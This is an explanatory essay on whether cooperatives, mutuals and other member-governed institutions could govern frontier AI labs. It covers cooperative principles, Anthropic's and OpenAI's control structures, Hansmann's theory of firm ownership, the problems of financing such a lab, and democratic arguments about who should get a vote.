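# Cooperatives, mutuals and other member-governed bodies as models for governing frontier AI

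## What member-governed institutions are, and who controls frontier models now

A member-governed institution is an organization whose enrolled members hold final authority and vote by right of membership, not in proportion to any capital they have put in. The most familiar kind is the cooperative, an enterprise owned and controlled by the people who use it, work in it or supply it, usually with one vote each. Mutuals, mostly insurers and savings institutions, belong to their customers and have no outside shareholders. According to the Landworkers' Alliance's *Cooperative Movement* (2019), at least 280 million people, almost a tenth of the world's employed population, work in cooperatives or "within the scope" of one.

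No body of members governs a frontier AI model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few small cooperatives do sell AI services. Investors own most large firms, partly because people who want only a financial return can agree easily. At the leading AI companies, however, founders, trustees and foundation directors hold much of the power that investors would normally have. Whether members could govern a frontier model depends on what member control means in practice and what they would be taking over.

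### How a cooperative works

The modern cooperative dates from 1844, when a group of weavers and other tradesmen opened their own shop in Rochdale, a mill town in northern England. Later cooperatives copied their rules. The International Cooperative Alliance, the movement's world federation, keeps the current version. Its *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, in the 1995 wording, defines a cooperative as an "autonomous association of persons" meeting common needs through an enterprise they jointly own and democratically control, and then sets out seven principles.

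The first principle makes membership voluntary and open to anyone who can use the services and will accept the responsibilities. Typically a person applies, pays for a small share and receives a vote. The second principle gives members equal votes, however much they spend. Members elect a board, which hires and dismisses the managers, and the managers decide what to stock and what to charge. Usually only the general meeting can choose or remove directors, change the rules, or approve a merger or closure. "Democratic control" in this sense means that members can dismiss the board, but they seldom set prices themselves.

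The third principle covers money. Suppose a cooperative grocer ends the year with a surplus of £100,000 on £2 million of members' purchases. The members vote to put £60,000 into reserves and return the other £40,000 in proportion to what each member spent, or two pence per pound. A member who spent £3,000 gets £60. Extra capital that members put into the shop earns limited interest, if any.

At least part of a cooperative's reserves is usually indivisible, meaning that members can never divide it among themselves. Without that rule, the current members of an old and wealthy cooperative could sell it to investors and keep what earlier generations saved. This conversion to investor ownership is called demutualization.

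The fourth principle lets a cooperative raise money from outsiders, but only on terms that keep the members in control. The third principle limits the return only on capital that members subscribe as a condition of membership, so nothing in the principles prevents a cooperative from paying outside investors a market return, as long as they get no control. This gap matters for anything as expensive as AI. The last three principles (education, cooperation among cooperatives, concern for the community) have less to do with who holds power.

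### The kinds of member-governed body

Cooperatives differ mainly in who may join. Shoppers or borrowers own a consumer cooperative, and employees own a worker cooperative. The members of a producer cooperative are independent businesses, such as dairy farms, that process or sell their output together. A multi-stakeholder cooperative has several classes of member, such as users and workers, each with its own share of the votes or board seats.

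That last type fits awkwardly with one member, one vote, because a few hundred workers may elect as many directors as a million users. The 1995 text gives no separate rule for member classes. The International Cooperative Alliance's draft revision, *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (June 2026), would let cooperatives with "discrete classes of members" adopt any suitable democratic basis their members choose.

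Customers of a mutual become members by taking out an insurance policy or opening an account, without buying a share. Some membership associations have no owners. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's set of proposals for giving workers and the public a voice in AI companies, cites the "constitutional democracy" of Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of the Linux operating system. Debian's members elect a leader and vote on its rules, but they receive no surplus and have no stake to sell.

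An AI company could in principle take any of these forms. Its members could be its subscribers, its engineers, the writers whose work went into the training data, or a mix of these groups with negotiated voting weights. The choice matters because these groups want different things from the model.

### What there is to govern in an AI model

A model is stored as a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has a copy can run or retrain the model. Controlling a model therefore means deciding what goes into that file and who may use it.

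A developer first trains a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts a very large body of text well, then shapes its behavior with examples and graded answers. In the second stage, the developer often trains the model to follow a written model specification, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The specification covers matters such as what the model should refuse, whose instructions prevail when a business customer and a user disagree, and how to handle contested political questions. Amending it changes the model's behavior only through further training, which is imprecise.

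Once the weights are fixed, the developer can still shape the model's behavior with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation. On a hosted service, inference (running the model to answer a request) happens on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can also monitor or block use of the model, or switch it off.

| Decision | What it settles | How quickly it can change |
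|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, scale, which abilities to build or leave out | Months, at great expense |
| Model specification | Intended conduct, refusals, whose instructions prevail | The text in a day; behavior only after more training |
| System prompt | Standing instructions for one product | Hours or less |
| Release | Who gets access, at what price, with which safeguards | Launch by launch; publishing the weights is irreversible |
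| Monitoring | Which uses the company inspects, blocks or reports | Continuously |
| Withdrawal | When to restrict or retire a model | Hours if hosted; impossible once the weights are public |

An annual meeting of members could plausibly debate a specification, but it could not approve each edit to a system prompt or respond quickly enough when someone finds a dangerous flaw in a released model. Every decision in the table also depends on how much to spend on computing and on whose terms. A group that controls the specification but not the budget may find that whoever controls the budget has already made the important choices.

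### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The sale closed on November 20, when Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

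The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three, according to the final prospectus as described in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust's power comes from a special class of stock that carries no claim on profits. It has places for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company. The board chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then, sitting trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

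Four of the five seats are filled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the members as Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The seven founders control the general vote through a company they own, the Founder LLC. It holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and issuing more stock cannot dilute that percentage. According to Lichtenberg, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's if most of the founders cannot agree, and the share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors will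 serve staggered three-year terms, an old defense against takeovers.

The other investors have almost no power over the company. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and Anthropic warned them in the filing that they will generally not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote." Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has a general vote. Zinner puts the whole sale, including a private placement with suppliers, at nearly $120 billion.

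That shows designers of cooperatives that investors will put up enormous sums without getting control. The evidence is incomplete, though, because these investors kept an unlimited claim on future profits, and a cooperative that returned most of its surplus to users would have much less to offer them.

The only part of Anthropic's structure that looks a little like membership is its employees' voting stock. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that has no economic rights but carries a vote on certain limited matters, so their vote comes from working there. That vote may matter, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

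It is hard for outsiders to tell how secure the trust is. Anthropic's 2023 explanation, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes "failsafe" provisions that allow large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops found no such override in the company's charter as it stood shortly before the share sale, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Members of a cooperative, by contrast, can normally read the rules under which somebody could abolish their vote.

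The trustees do not govern Claude directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. They choose directors, directors supervise executives, and executives and staff decide how to train, release, price and moderate the model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can also stop company decisions, which goes further than the right to advance notice that Anthropic described in 2023.

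In 2023 Anthropic justified its trust by arguing that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public has no contract and so no way to charge for the harm it suffers. The larger a company's effects on outsiders, the worse ordinary corporate governance serves them. If this is right, it counts against a cooperative of paying users as well as against shareholders, because users can already bargain with the company. It is a weaker argument for trustees who choose their own successors, because the public cannot remove them, though they may well have the public in mind.

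### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by contrast started as a nonprofit with no shareholders. *Who should control AI?* (Griffin, 2025) recounts its history. The founders hoped in 2015 for $1 billion in donations, but three years later they had $137 million. In 2019 they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with investors' returns capped at 100 times their stake. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees, nonprofits and law firms petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change. In May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge, but it did remove the cap on returns.

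OpenAI's conversion took effect in October 2025, on terms agreed with the two attorneys general. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. It held only about a quarter of the equity then, so its control comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake. Under the terms, directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's own directors choose who sits on its board, and the public has no vote.

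Those terms may not last. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the arrangement who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change them if the structure got in the way of selling shares to the public. Still, two elected or publicly accountable officials had to approve this structure, which is more outside involvement than Anthropic's trust has had.

OpenAI also provided the only real test of a mission-minded board against a frontier lab's management. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He was back four days later (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. More than 700 employees had signed a letter demanding his return, according to Griffin, and Microsoft had offered to hire him.

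The directors had the formal right to do what they did, but they had no hold over the staff and the corporate partner, who could leave together and rebuild the work elsewhere. A board elected by members would have had the same legal power and faced the same threat. The backing of a million voters might have made the board firmer or the employees more hesitant. One episode cannot settle that, but it does show that winning a vote does not guarantee control of a lab.

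### What a user can decide

A user of Claude or ChatGPT can choose between models, write personal instructions, rate answers, adjust some privacy settings and stop paying. A business that builds on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can write its own system prompt, within the developer's usage rules. These customer powers can matter in aggregate because both companies need revenue, but each person exercises them alone and mostly by leaving.

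Using either service does not give anyone a vote for a director, a trustee or a member of the foundation's board. Users cannot amend the specification, delay a release, stop the company from retiring an older model that their work depends on, or learn more about how it monitors them than it chooses to publish. A Claude subscriber can now buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq and, as a minority shareholder, vote for three of the seven directors.

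## Economic theory of which group should own a firm

Someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT deals with the developer only as a customer. Most customers of most firms are in the same position, but there are large exceptions, such as farmers who own the company that sells their grain and policyholders who own their insurer. *Ownership of the Firm* (1988), by the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann, gives the best-known explanation of where the exceptions occur. He expanded the theory in a book, *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996).

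### Two kinds of cost

Hansmann uses "patron" to mean anyone who deals with a firm, whether as a customer, worker, supplier or lender. A firm's owners are those with the right both to control it and to keep its net earnings. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, notes that owners are nearly always patrons of some kind. Shareholders, for example, supply the firm's capital.

Ownership protects a group that would do badly by dealing with the firm at arm's length. Farmers who have only one buyer for their wheat get a low price. A shopkeeper who has spent heavily to join a hardware chain cannot easily leave when the chain raises its fees, which economists call lock-in. Early in the twentieth century, farmers could not tell what was in a sack of fertilizer, and some manufacturers took advantage of this. Buyers of whole-life insurance had to trust the insurer for decades not to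 gamble with their premiums. Hansmann calls such losses, and the trouble people take to avoid them, the costs of contracting. In all these trades, the vulnerable group often ended up owning the firm.

Owning a firm also has costs. The owners bear the risk of loss, must monitor the managers and must reach decisions together. Even a group that suffers badly as customers may be so poorly suited to ownership that total costs are lower if someone else owns the firm.

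Suppose a firm has n groups of patrons. If group j owns it, the total cost T is:

T(j) = O(j) + C(1, j) + C(2, j) + … + C(n, j)

Here O(j) is the cost of ownership to group j, including the costs of risk, supervision and collective decisions. C(i, j) is the cost of dealing with group i by contract when group j owns the firm. C(j, j), the cost of the owners' dealings with their own firm, is small because a group has little reason to cheat itself. The most efficient owner is the group with the lowest T.

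Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors own a small town's only electricity company. Ownership costs them 2, and high prices and price regulation cost households 8, so the total is 10. If the households owned the company, meetings and weaker supervision would cost them 4, and raising capital from outsiders would cost another 3. The total would be 7, so the households are the better owners. But if disagreements among the households doubled their cost of ownership to 8, the total would be 11, and investors would be the better owners.

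Hansmann expects competition to favor whichever form of ownership costs least, so he treats the pattern of ownership in an industry as evidence about those costs. This works only if ownership can change hands easily and the law does not favor one form. Hansmann thinks both conditions hold reasonably well in the United States.

### Why similar interests matter so much

Employees usually know more about managers' performance than scattered shareholders do, yet shareholders own most large companies. Families dominate American grain farming, although a family that depends on a single crop cannot easily absorb a poor harvest. Hansmann concludes from such cases that neither the ability to supervise managers nor the ability to bear risk usually decides who owns a firm. How easily the owners can agree seems to matter much more.

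The evidence for this is that firms try hard to keep their owners alike. Farm cooperatives typically handle one crop, even though handling several would save money and reduce risk. Employee-owned firms usually belong to one kind of worker, such as a bus company's drivers or a law firm's senior lawyers. Leading law firms once commonly divided profits among partners by age, which gave partners no financial reason to work harder but left them little to argue about. Hardware stores often own the chain they belong to, while fast-food outlets rarely do. Hansmann argues that this is because a fast-food chain must be able to expel an outlet that serves bad food, and co-owners find it hard to expel each other.

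Even people with the same relationship to a firm can want different things. A review of *The Ownership of Enterprise* gives the example of older employees, who may prefer safer policies than younger ones.

Differences do less harm when the owners have a simple rule for settling them. *The ownership of firms* (2018), a summary of Hansmann's work, argues that workers who do different jobs can divide the earnings without much trouble if they can measure what each contributes. A cooperative of AI users would have a simple rule for dividing money, a refund in proportion to spending, but none for deciding how a model should discuss abortion.

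All this evidence is indirect, because Hansmann infers the costs by looking at which kinds of firms exist. He concedes that it isn't clear whether most of the cost comes from arguing or from bad decisions, and that systematic evidence is lacking on how quickly mixed ownership becomes rarer as the number of owners grows.

### Majority votes and average wishes

In *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore modeled the bad decisions. The paper compares a members' cooperative with a firm with an outside owner, and applies the comparison to exchanges.

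When members vote on how much of something to buy, the winning choice is usually the one preferred by the median member, the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by preference. The best choice for the group depends on the average. If some members feel much more strongly than the rest, the median and the average can be far apart. Hart and Moore find that a cooperative becomes less efficient relative to outside ownership as its members' interests become more skewed and as competition increases.

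Suppose a cooperative with 100 members is considering a feature that costs 1,000, or 10 per member. Sixty members value it at 11 each and forty have no use for it. The sixty gain 1 each and vote yes, so it passes. Together, the members pay 1,000 for something worth 660 to them, a loss of 340.

Now suppose sixty members value the feature at 5 each, and forty value it at 50 each, perhaps because they are blind and can hardly use the product without it. The feature is worth 2,300 to the group and still costs 1,000. But each of the sixty would pay 10 for something worth 5 to them, so they vote it down, and the group misses a gain of 1,300.

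An outside owner can also get this wrong. *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) finds that such an owner tends to suit the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving. Suppose the sixty would leave if the price rose by more than 5. An owner who wanted to keep them could collect only an extra 500 from all hundred customers, and so would not build the feature either. Under perfect competition, however, the outside owner in the paper's model makes the best decision, while a cooperative typically does not, partly because its members use any cost advantage to shield themselves from competition. The cooperative does make the best decision, by a unanimous vote, when its members all rank the options in the same order.

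Members could avoid both bad votes above by bargaining. In the first case, the forty could pay 3 each to have the plan dropped, which would give each of the sixty 2, more than the 1 they stood to gain. In the second, the forty could pay the whole cost, 25 each, and still be 25 better off. A hundred people might manage such a deal, but ten million strangers could do so only if the cooperative built it into its prices by charging extra for features that only some members want.

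An AI developer can often offer a different tone or longer answers as an option, so members don't need to vote on them. Votes matter for decisions that apply to every member, such as whether to train a model with dangerous abilities or what it should refuse to tell anyone. Users probably agree that a model should be accurate, cheap and secure, and on those points Hart and Moore's theory favors cooperatives, but competition already pushes investor-owned labs in the same direction. On the contested questions, which are much of the reason for wanting member control, a majority vote is a poor guide to what members want on average.

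### The possible owners of a frontier lab

The table below applies Hansmann's costs to five groups that could own a frontier lab. The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has measured these costs.

| Group | Cost of dealing with the lab by contract | Ability to supervise managers | Ease of agreement | Ability to supply capital and bear risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Moderate: quality and data use are hard to check, but switching is easy | Poor | Very low | Small sums each |
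| Business customers | Moderate, and rising as they build on one model | Good among the largest | Low to moderate | Considerable |
| Employees | Low while rival labs want to hire them | Very good | Moderate | Small next to the need |
| Data contributors | High: many have no contract at all | Poor | Low, except on payment | Very small |
| Investors | High: they cannot easily get their money back once the lab has spent it | Fair | High | Very large, with the risk spread widely |

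Among a lab's customers, businesses look like the most plausible owners. They supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). They are also few enough to organize. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the year to September, and more than 11,900 brought in at least $100,000 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A body of 250 firms could meet in one room and hire its own experts. But some of those firms would be competitors, and they would have no particular reason to look after individual users.

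How much any of these customers would gain from ownership depends on how hard it is for them to switch suppliers. At present, switching seems fairly easy. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter. Switching may become harder, as Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to move business customers into multi-year contracts they cannot cancel by offering lower prices. A firm that has rebuilt its software around one model also has more to lose by switching.

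The argument for user ownership would become much stronger if one lab pulled far ahead. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a scenario in which a single company develops artificial general intelligence while governments hold back its competitors. That company's customers would be in the same position as wheat farmers with only one buyer. Both theories favor user ownership in this case, since Hart and Moore also find that cooperatives do relatively better when there is less competition. However, it would be very late by then to start organizing a cooperative.

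Users also cannot easily tell whether the developer has quietly made a model cheaper and worse, or what it does with their conversations. This resembles the fertilizer problem, but by Hansmann's account, investor-owned manufacturers regained that market once disclosure rules made the quality of fertilizer visible. Reputation may also reduce the need for cooperatives. Herbst (2016) describes a model by Vlassopoulos in which for-profit firms are always preferable if they can sustain a reputation. Audits of AI companies could therefore remove much of the economic reason for user ownership, though they would not give users any say over what the model should do.

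Where patrons are vulnerable but too scattered to act as owners, Hansmann predicts a nonprofit, which has no owners. Donors to a famine charity cannot see what their money buys, so they rely on a rule against distributing profits, rather than a vote, for protection. Individual AI users fit this description fairly well, so OpenAI's nonprofit origins and Anthropic's trust are closer than a cooperative to what Hansmann predicts for them. The weakness of a nonprofit is that it has to rely on its managers' pride and professionalism in place of a profit motive.

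Employees would be excellent supervisors, but they can also leave for rival employers, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power that gives them without ownership. Hansmann thinks employee ownership suits law firms because the partners do similar work and need little capital. Investment banks have moved to investor ownership as their capital needs have grown. A frontier lab needs much more capital than a law firm, and its researchers, salespeople and lawyers do very different jobs.

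Writers and artists whose work is in the training data may have the worst bargaining position of any group, because many never made a contract with the lab and so are not, strictly speaking, its patrons. They share an interest in being paid, which suggests something like a farmers' marketing cooperative that would license their work collectively without needing to own the lab.

### What a frontier lab costs

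Hansmann's main explanation for investor ownership is that lenders are easy to exploit. A firm with long-term loans can gamble with the money or pay it out to its owners, leaving the lenders with the losses. Giving ownership to the people who supply the capital removes this incentive. This matters more for firms that need a lot of capital, as frontier labs do.

Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. In the third quarter it had revenue of nearly $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. According to Rijo, the company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, and also on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

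Its future obligations are far larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts them at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in only $67.8 billion over those 12 months, so it needs to keep growing just to cover those bills. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount, about $441 billion, even if demand fell short.

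Investors provided the financial cushion. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it sold shares to the public. According to Tully, $65 billion of that came from a round in May. The November sales added nearly $120 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing stockholders who sold 23.6 million shares alongside the company's own (Anthropic 2026).

Buying an existing lab would be harder still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's implied value at about $1.5 trillion. To buy half the company, ten million users would each have to pay about $75,000, and under the present charter they would still not control it.

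### How a cooperative could raise the money

Member shares would raise very little from individuals. Ten million users paying $100 each would raise $1 billion, enough to cover about five days of the annual $70.7 billion. Business customers could contribute much more. If 11,900 of them had split Anthropic's November funding equally, each would have paid about $10 million. That would be unreasonable for a customer that spends $100,000 a year, but the largest might manage it, so contributions would have to depend on usage. The large contributors would then probably want votes in proportion to their contributions. This would break the usual rule of one member, one vote, but it has precedent. Hansmann notes that farm marketing cooperatives commonly allocate votes in proportion to the crops each member supplies.

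Retained surplus is more promising once a lab is profitable. By Tully's account, Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. At that pace, Anthropic would need 15 years to accumulate what the November share sales raised in a few days. The pace could rise quickly with revenue. But Anthropic spent investors' money to reach this point, and a new cooperative would have no surplus to retain.

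Members and managers would also disagree about how much of the firm's earnings to retain. Managers like large reserves because they make the firm bigger and safer, and Hansmann considers excessive retention one of the few ways managers can do much against the owners' interests. Members who expect to switch to another firm's model next year would prefer lower prices now, especially if the reserves are indivisible, so that members get nothing back when they leave.

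Debt leaves votes with the members, at least formally. But lenders want assets they can seize, and a lab's main assets, its chips and models, are poor collateral because they age quickly. Renting computers avoids much of the initial outlay. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half was only $482 million, according to Tully, because it mostly used other companies' data centers. But a supplier that builds a data center for one tenant takes a lender's risk, and would want to know how a cooperative without $122 billion in cash intended to pay. Lenders and suppliers could protect themselves with conditions on spending or prices, but enough of those conditions would leave members with little to decide.

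Non-voting shares are the most obvious way to raise large sums, and Anthropic already has them. Its Class N stock has the same economic rights as its ordinary stock but no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Strategic business partners hold most of it, though under Hansmann's theory one would expect them to be more reluctant to hold stock without votes.

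A cooperative of users would have a harder time selling such stock. Anthropic's founders own ordinary stock as well as their controlling share, so they lose money when profits fall. Users who controlled a lab would gain from low prices. If they had voted for a 10% price cut in the third quarter, and usage had stayed the same, they would have saved about $1.7 billion at the investors' expense. Investors who expected this would pay less for their shares or demand protection, such as a fixed return or a veto over price cuts. A worker cooperative would have the same problem, because its members would gain from higher wages. Some compromise seems possible, but members and investors would have to negotiate it before anyone put in money.

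Governments could also fund a member-owned frontier lab. Bostrom mentions subsidies, tax breaks and stock purchases as ways for them to help an AI company. Public lending has helped cooperatives before, notably the rural electricity cooperatives that the US government financed from the 1930s. But a government that provided tens of billions of dollars to a frontier lab would probably want more influence than it had over those cooperatives, and members might end up answering to the government instead of to investors.

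Bostrom would rather keep investor ownership and spread the shares as widely as possible, including to governments and charities that could vote on behalf of poor people. He compares investor ownership with a nationalized American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everybody has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient for world stock ownership is an estimated 0.90 to 0.92. It would be 0.96 for a project in which all Americans had an equal stake and nobody else had any.

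By the same calculation, a cooperative with equal votes would have to enroll 8 to 10% of humanity, or roughly 650 to 800 million people, to match the score for stock ownership. A smaller cooperative would be more unequal than stock ownership by this measure, though its members would be equal to each other. Bostrom's figures also assume that shares bring influence, which is hardly true of Anthropic's shares.

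A mix of these sources could probably finance a modest lab, and a cooperative that adapted somebody else's published weights would need much less money. Only outside investors, very large customers or governments have enough money to finance a lab on Anthropic's scale.

### Replies to Hansmann

Some cooperatives with mixed memberships have lasted. Eroski, a supermarket chain based in Spain's Basque Country, has had both shoppers and workers as members for decades, and each group fills half the seats on its governing council. Elster (1989) argues that pure worker cooperatives, in which all the workers and only the workers hold equal ownership rights, are rare. Many have outside owners, workers who own nothing, or unequal shares. A cooperative can therefore survive without its owners being strictly alike. But Elster adds that a firm that departs far enough from the pure form is no longer a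 cooperative in any meaningful sense, and that profitable cooperatives often attract private owners or become privately owned. Shoppers and shop workers also have fewer things to disagree about than the users of a general-purpose AI model.

A second objection concerns Hansmann's use of existing firms as evidence. If cooperatives are rare because they have trouble getting started, their rarity is weak evidence of how well they would work. Elster notes that they tend to begin in unfavorable circumstances, which helps explain why some fail. Law also affects which forms of ownership are common, as Hansmann acknowledges in the case of the professions, where rules have sometimes required employee ownership. Vaheesan and Schneider, in *Cooperative Enterprise as an Antimonopoly Strategy*, treat cooperative ownership as something policy could encourage to limit monopoly. This objection seems right,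 and it is a good reason not to read too much into the absence of a frontier AI cooperative in an industry little more than a decade old. However, it does not address the cost of computing, which a cooperative would still have to meet.

The formula also leaves out the outsiders whom Anthropic's trust is meant to protect. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the formula omits the losses of people who never bought anything from the model's developer. Hansmann developed his theory to explain who owns grain elevators and law firms, where such harms are usually small. *The foundations of the “public organisation”* cites a different approach, Blair's 1996 suggestion that decision-makers' obligations to a firm's patrons and the wider public are based on membership rather than ownership. On that view, choosing the members is partly a moral question, and people may have a claim to a vote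 even if this makes the firm more expensive to run.

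## Democratic arguments about who should be a member

Political philosophers call the question of who should get a vote the "boundary problem". A vote cannot settle it from scratch, because someone must first decide who takes part. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, adds that a democratic method is not enough if the wrong group uses it. For example, if Anthropic's seven founders made every decision by one person, one vote, that would not be democratic control of Claude.

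### Those a decision affects and those it binds

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes three main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only the people the decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives it to all and only those subject to the decision, roughly as residents are subject to a country's laws. The affinity principle gives it to people who share national, social or cultural ties. Most of the debate is about the first two.

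Suppose a bank uses Claude to screen loan applications. The bank has accepted Anthropic's terms, and its loan officers have to work within the model's limits, so both are plausibly subject to the model specification. A woman who applies for a loan has not accepted those terms and may not know that a model screened her application. If she is refused the loan, the model has affected her at least as much as it affects the bank, so the all-affected principle includes her. It also includes the builder she would have hired, and it is hard to say whom it would exclude.

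In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) argues that giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision would mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on most decisions. Limiting the vote to people whom the decision actually affects is circular, because whom it affects depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. The electorate therefore has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. But somebody also chose those options, and leaving one off the ballot can matter as much as voting it down, so the electorate must include everyone whom any possible option might affect.

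Giving everyone in the world a vote sounds less absurd for a frontier model than for a town council. A vote on whether Claude should answer detailed questions about viruses could matter to anyone at risk of infection. Goodin accepts the case for a worldwide electorate in principle. Where one isn't feasible, he considers limiting what a group can do to outsiders, or making it compensate them.

Goodin points out that a country's laws also bind many foreigners, so the all-subjected principle doesn't keep the electorate as small as it seems to. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for the most credible version of the principle and find that even that version has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle.

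Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only effects on essential interests in self-development and self-determination. The loan applicant would probably qualify, while someone who merely finds AI-written emails annoying would not. Warren does not intend the principle to replace existing memberships. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, rejects both principles as they stand. He argues that a group has to settle at the same time who votes, whom its decisions cover and which issues it may decide.

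Miller's advice seems the most useful for designing an AI cooperative, because it allows different electorates for different questions. Users alone could vote on a model's default tone, for example, while releasing a model that might help someone attack a power grid could also require the consent of outsiders' representatives.

### Weighting votes by stake

In the best-developed reply to Goodin, *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) accept a very large electorate but argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On their view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. Otherwise, voting power should shrink with a person's stake, and people with no stake should have no vote.

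They also prove a small theorem. In a choice between options x and y, give each voter the weight

w = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

Here I(x) measures how well option x serves the voter's interests, and f is a function that can count the interests of badly off people more heavily. Each person votes for the option that is better for them. Since the weight of each vote equals what that voter stands to gain or lose, the winning option is always the one with the higher total of f(I) across all voters.

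Weighting votes this way would correct both of the bad majority votes in the previous section. If f counts everyone's gains and losses equally, the forty members who would each gain 40 from the feature have a combined weight of 1,600, against 300 for the sixty who would each lose 5, so the feature passes. In the other vote, the sixty members who would each gain 1 have a combined weight of 60, against 400 for the forty who would each lose 10, so the wasteful plan fails.

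One difficulty is that someone has to measure the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that people often know roughly how large the stakes are without knowing which way anyone will vote. They also base stakes on effects on people's lives rather than strength of feeling, so members could not gain votes just by being angry. This works well enough for a new road, where the people next to it have the most to lose. It is much harder to compare a translator who loses her living with a million users who each save a few minutes a week, and whoever makes that comparison largely determines the result of the vote.

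Members' voting weights would also have to change from one decision to the next. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that a person's weight on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her. An AI cooperative could not calculate this for each member and each vote, but it could give rough weights to a few large classes of member.

### Users and employees

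The practical problem of enrollment differs a good deal between the groups that might govern a lab.

| Group | How members could prove eligibility | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Users | An account, plus a check that one person holds it | Non-users, including people whom other people's use affects |
| Employees | The payroll | Contractors, such as people who grade a model's answers, and all outsiders |
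| Contributors of training data | Copyright records for books; very little for anonymous web text | People who have published nothing |
| Citizens of one state | The electoral roll or a passport | Foreigners, including foreign users |
| Everyone affected | No register exists | Nobody in principle; in practice, people without documents or internet access |
| Organizations | Audited membership lists | People who belong to no organization |

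Users have a good claim to membership under the all-subjected principle, since the model specification shapes every answer they get. Their claim is weaker than a citizen's because changing models is easier than changing countries, though it is stronger for users whose employers picked the model than for other users. A cooperative would have to decide whether a firm that pays for 10,000 workers gets one vote, 10,000 votes, or none because the workers vote for themselves. Allocating votes by spending would have given businesses about 80% of the votes at Anthropic, based on its revenue in the first half of 2026. Giving each account one vote would encourage people to open fake accounts.

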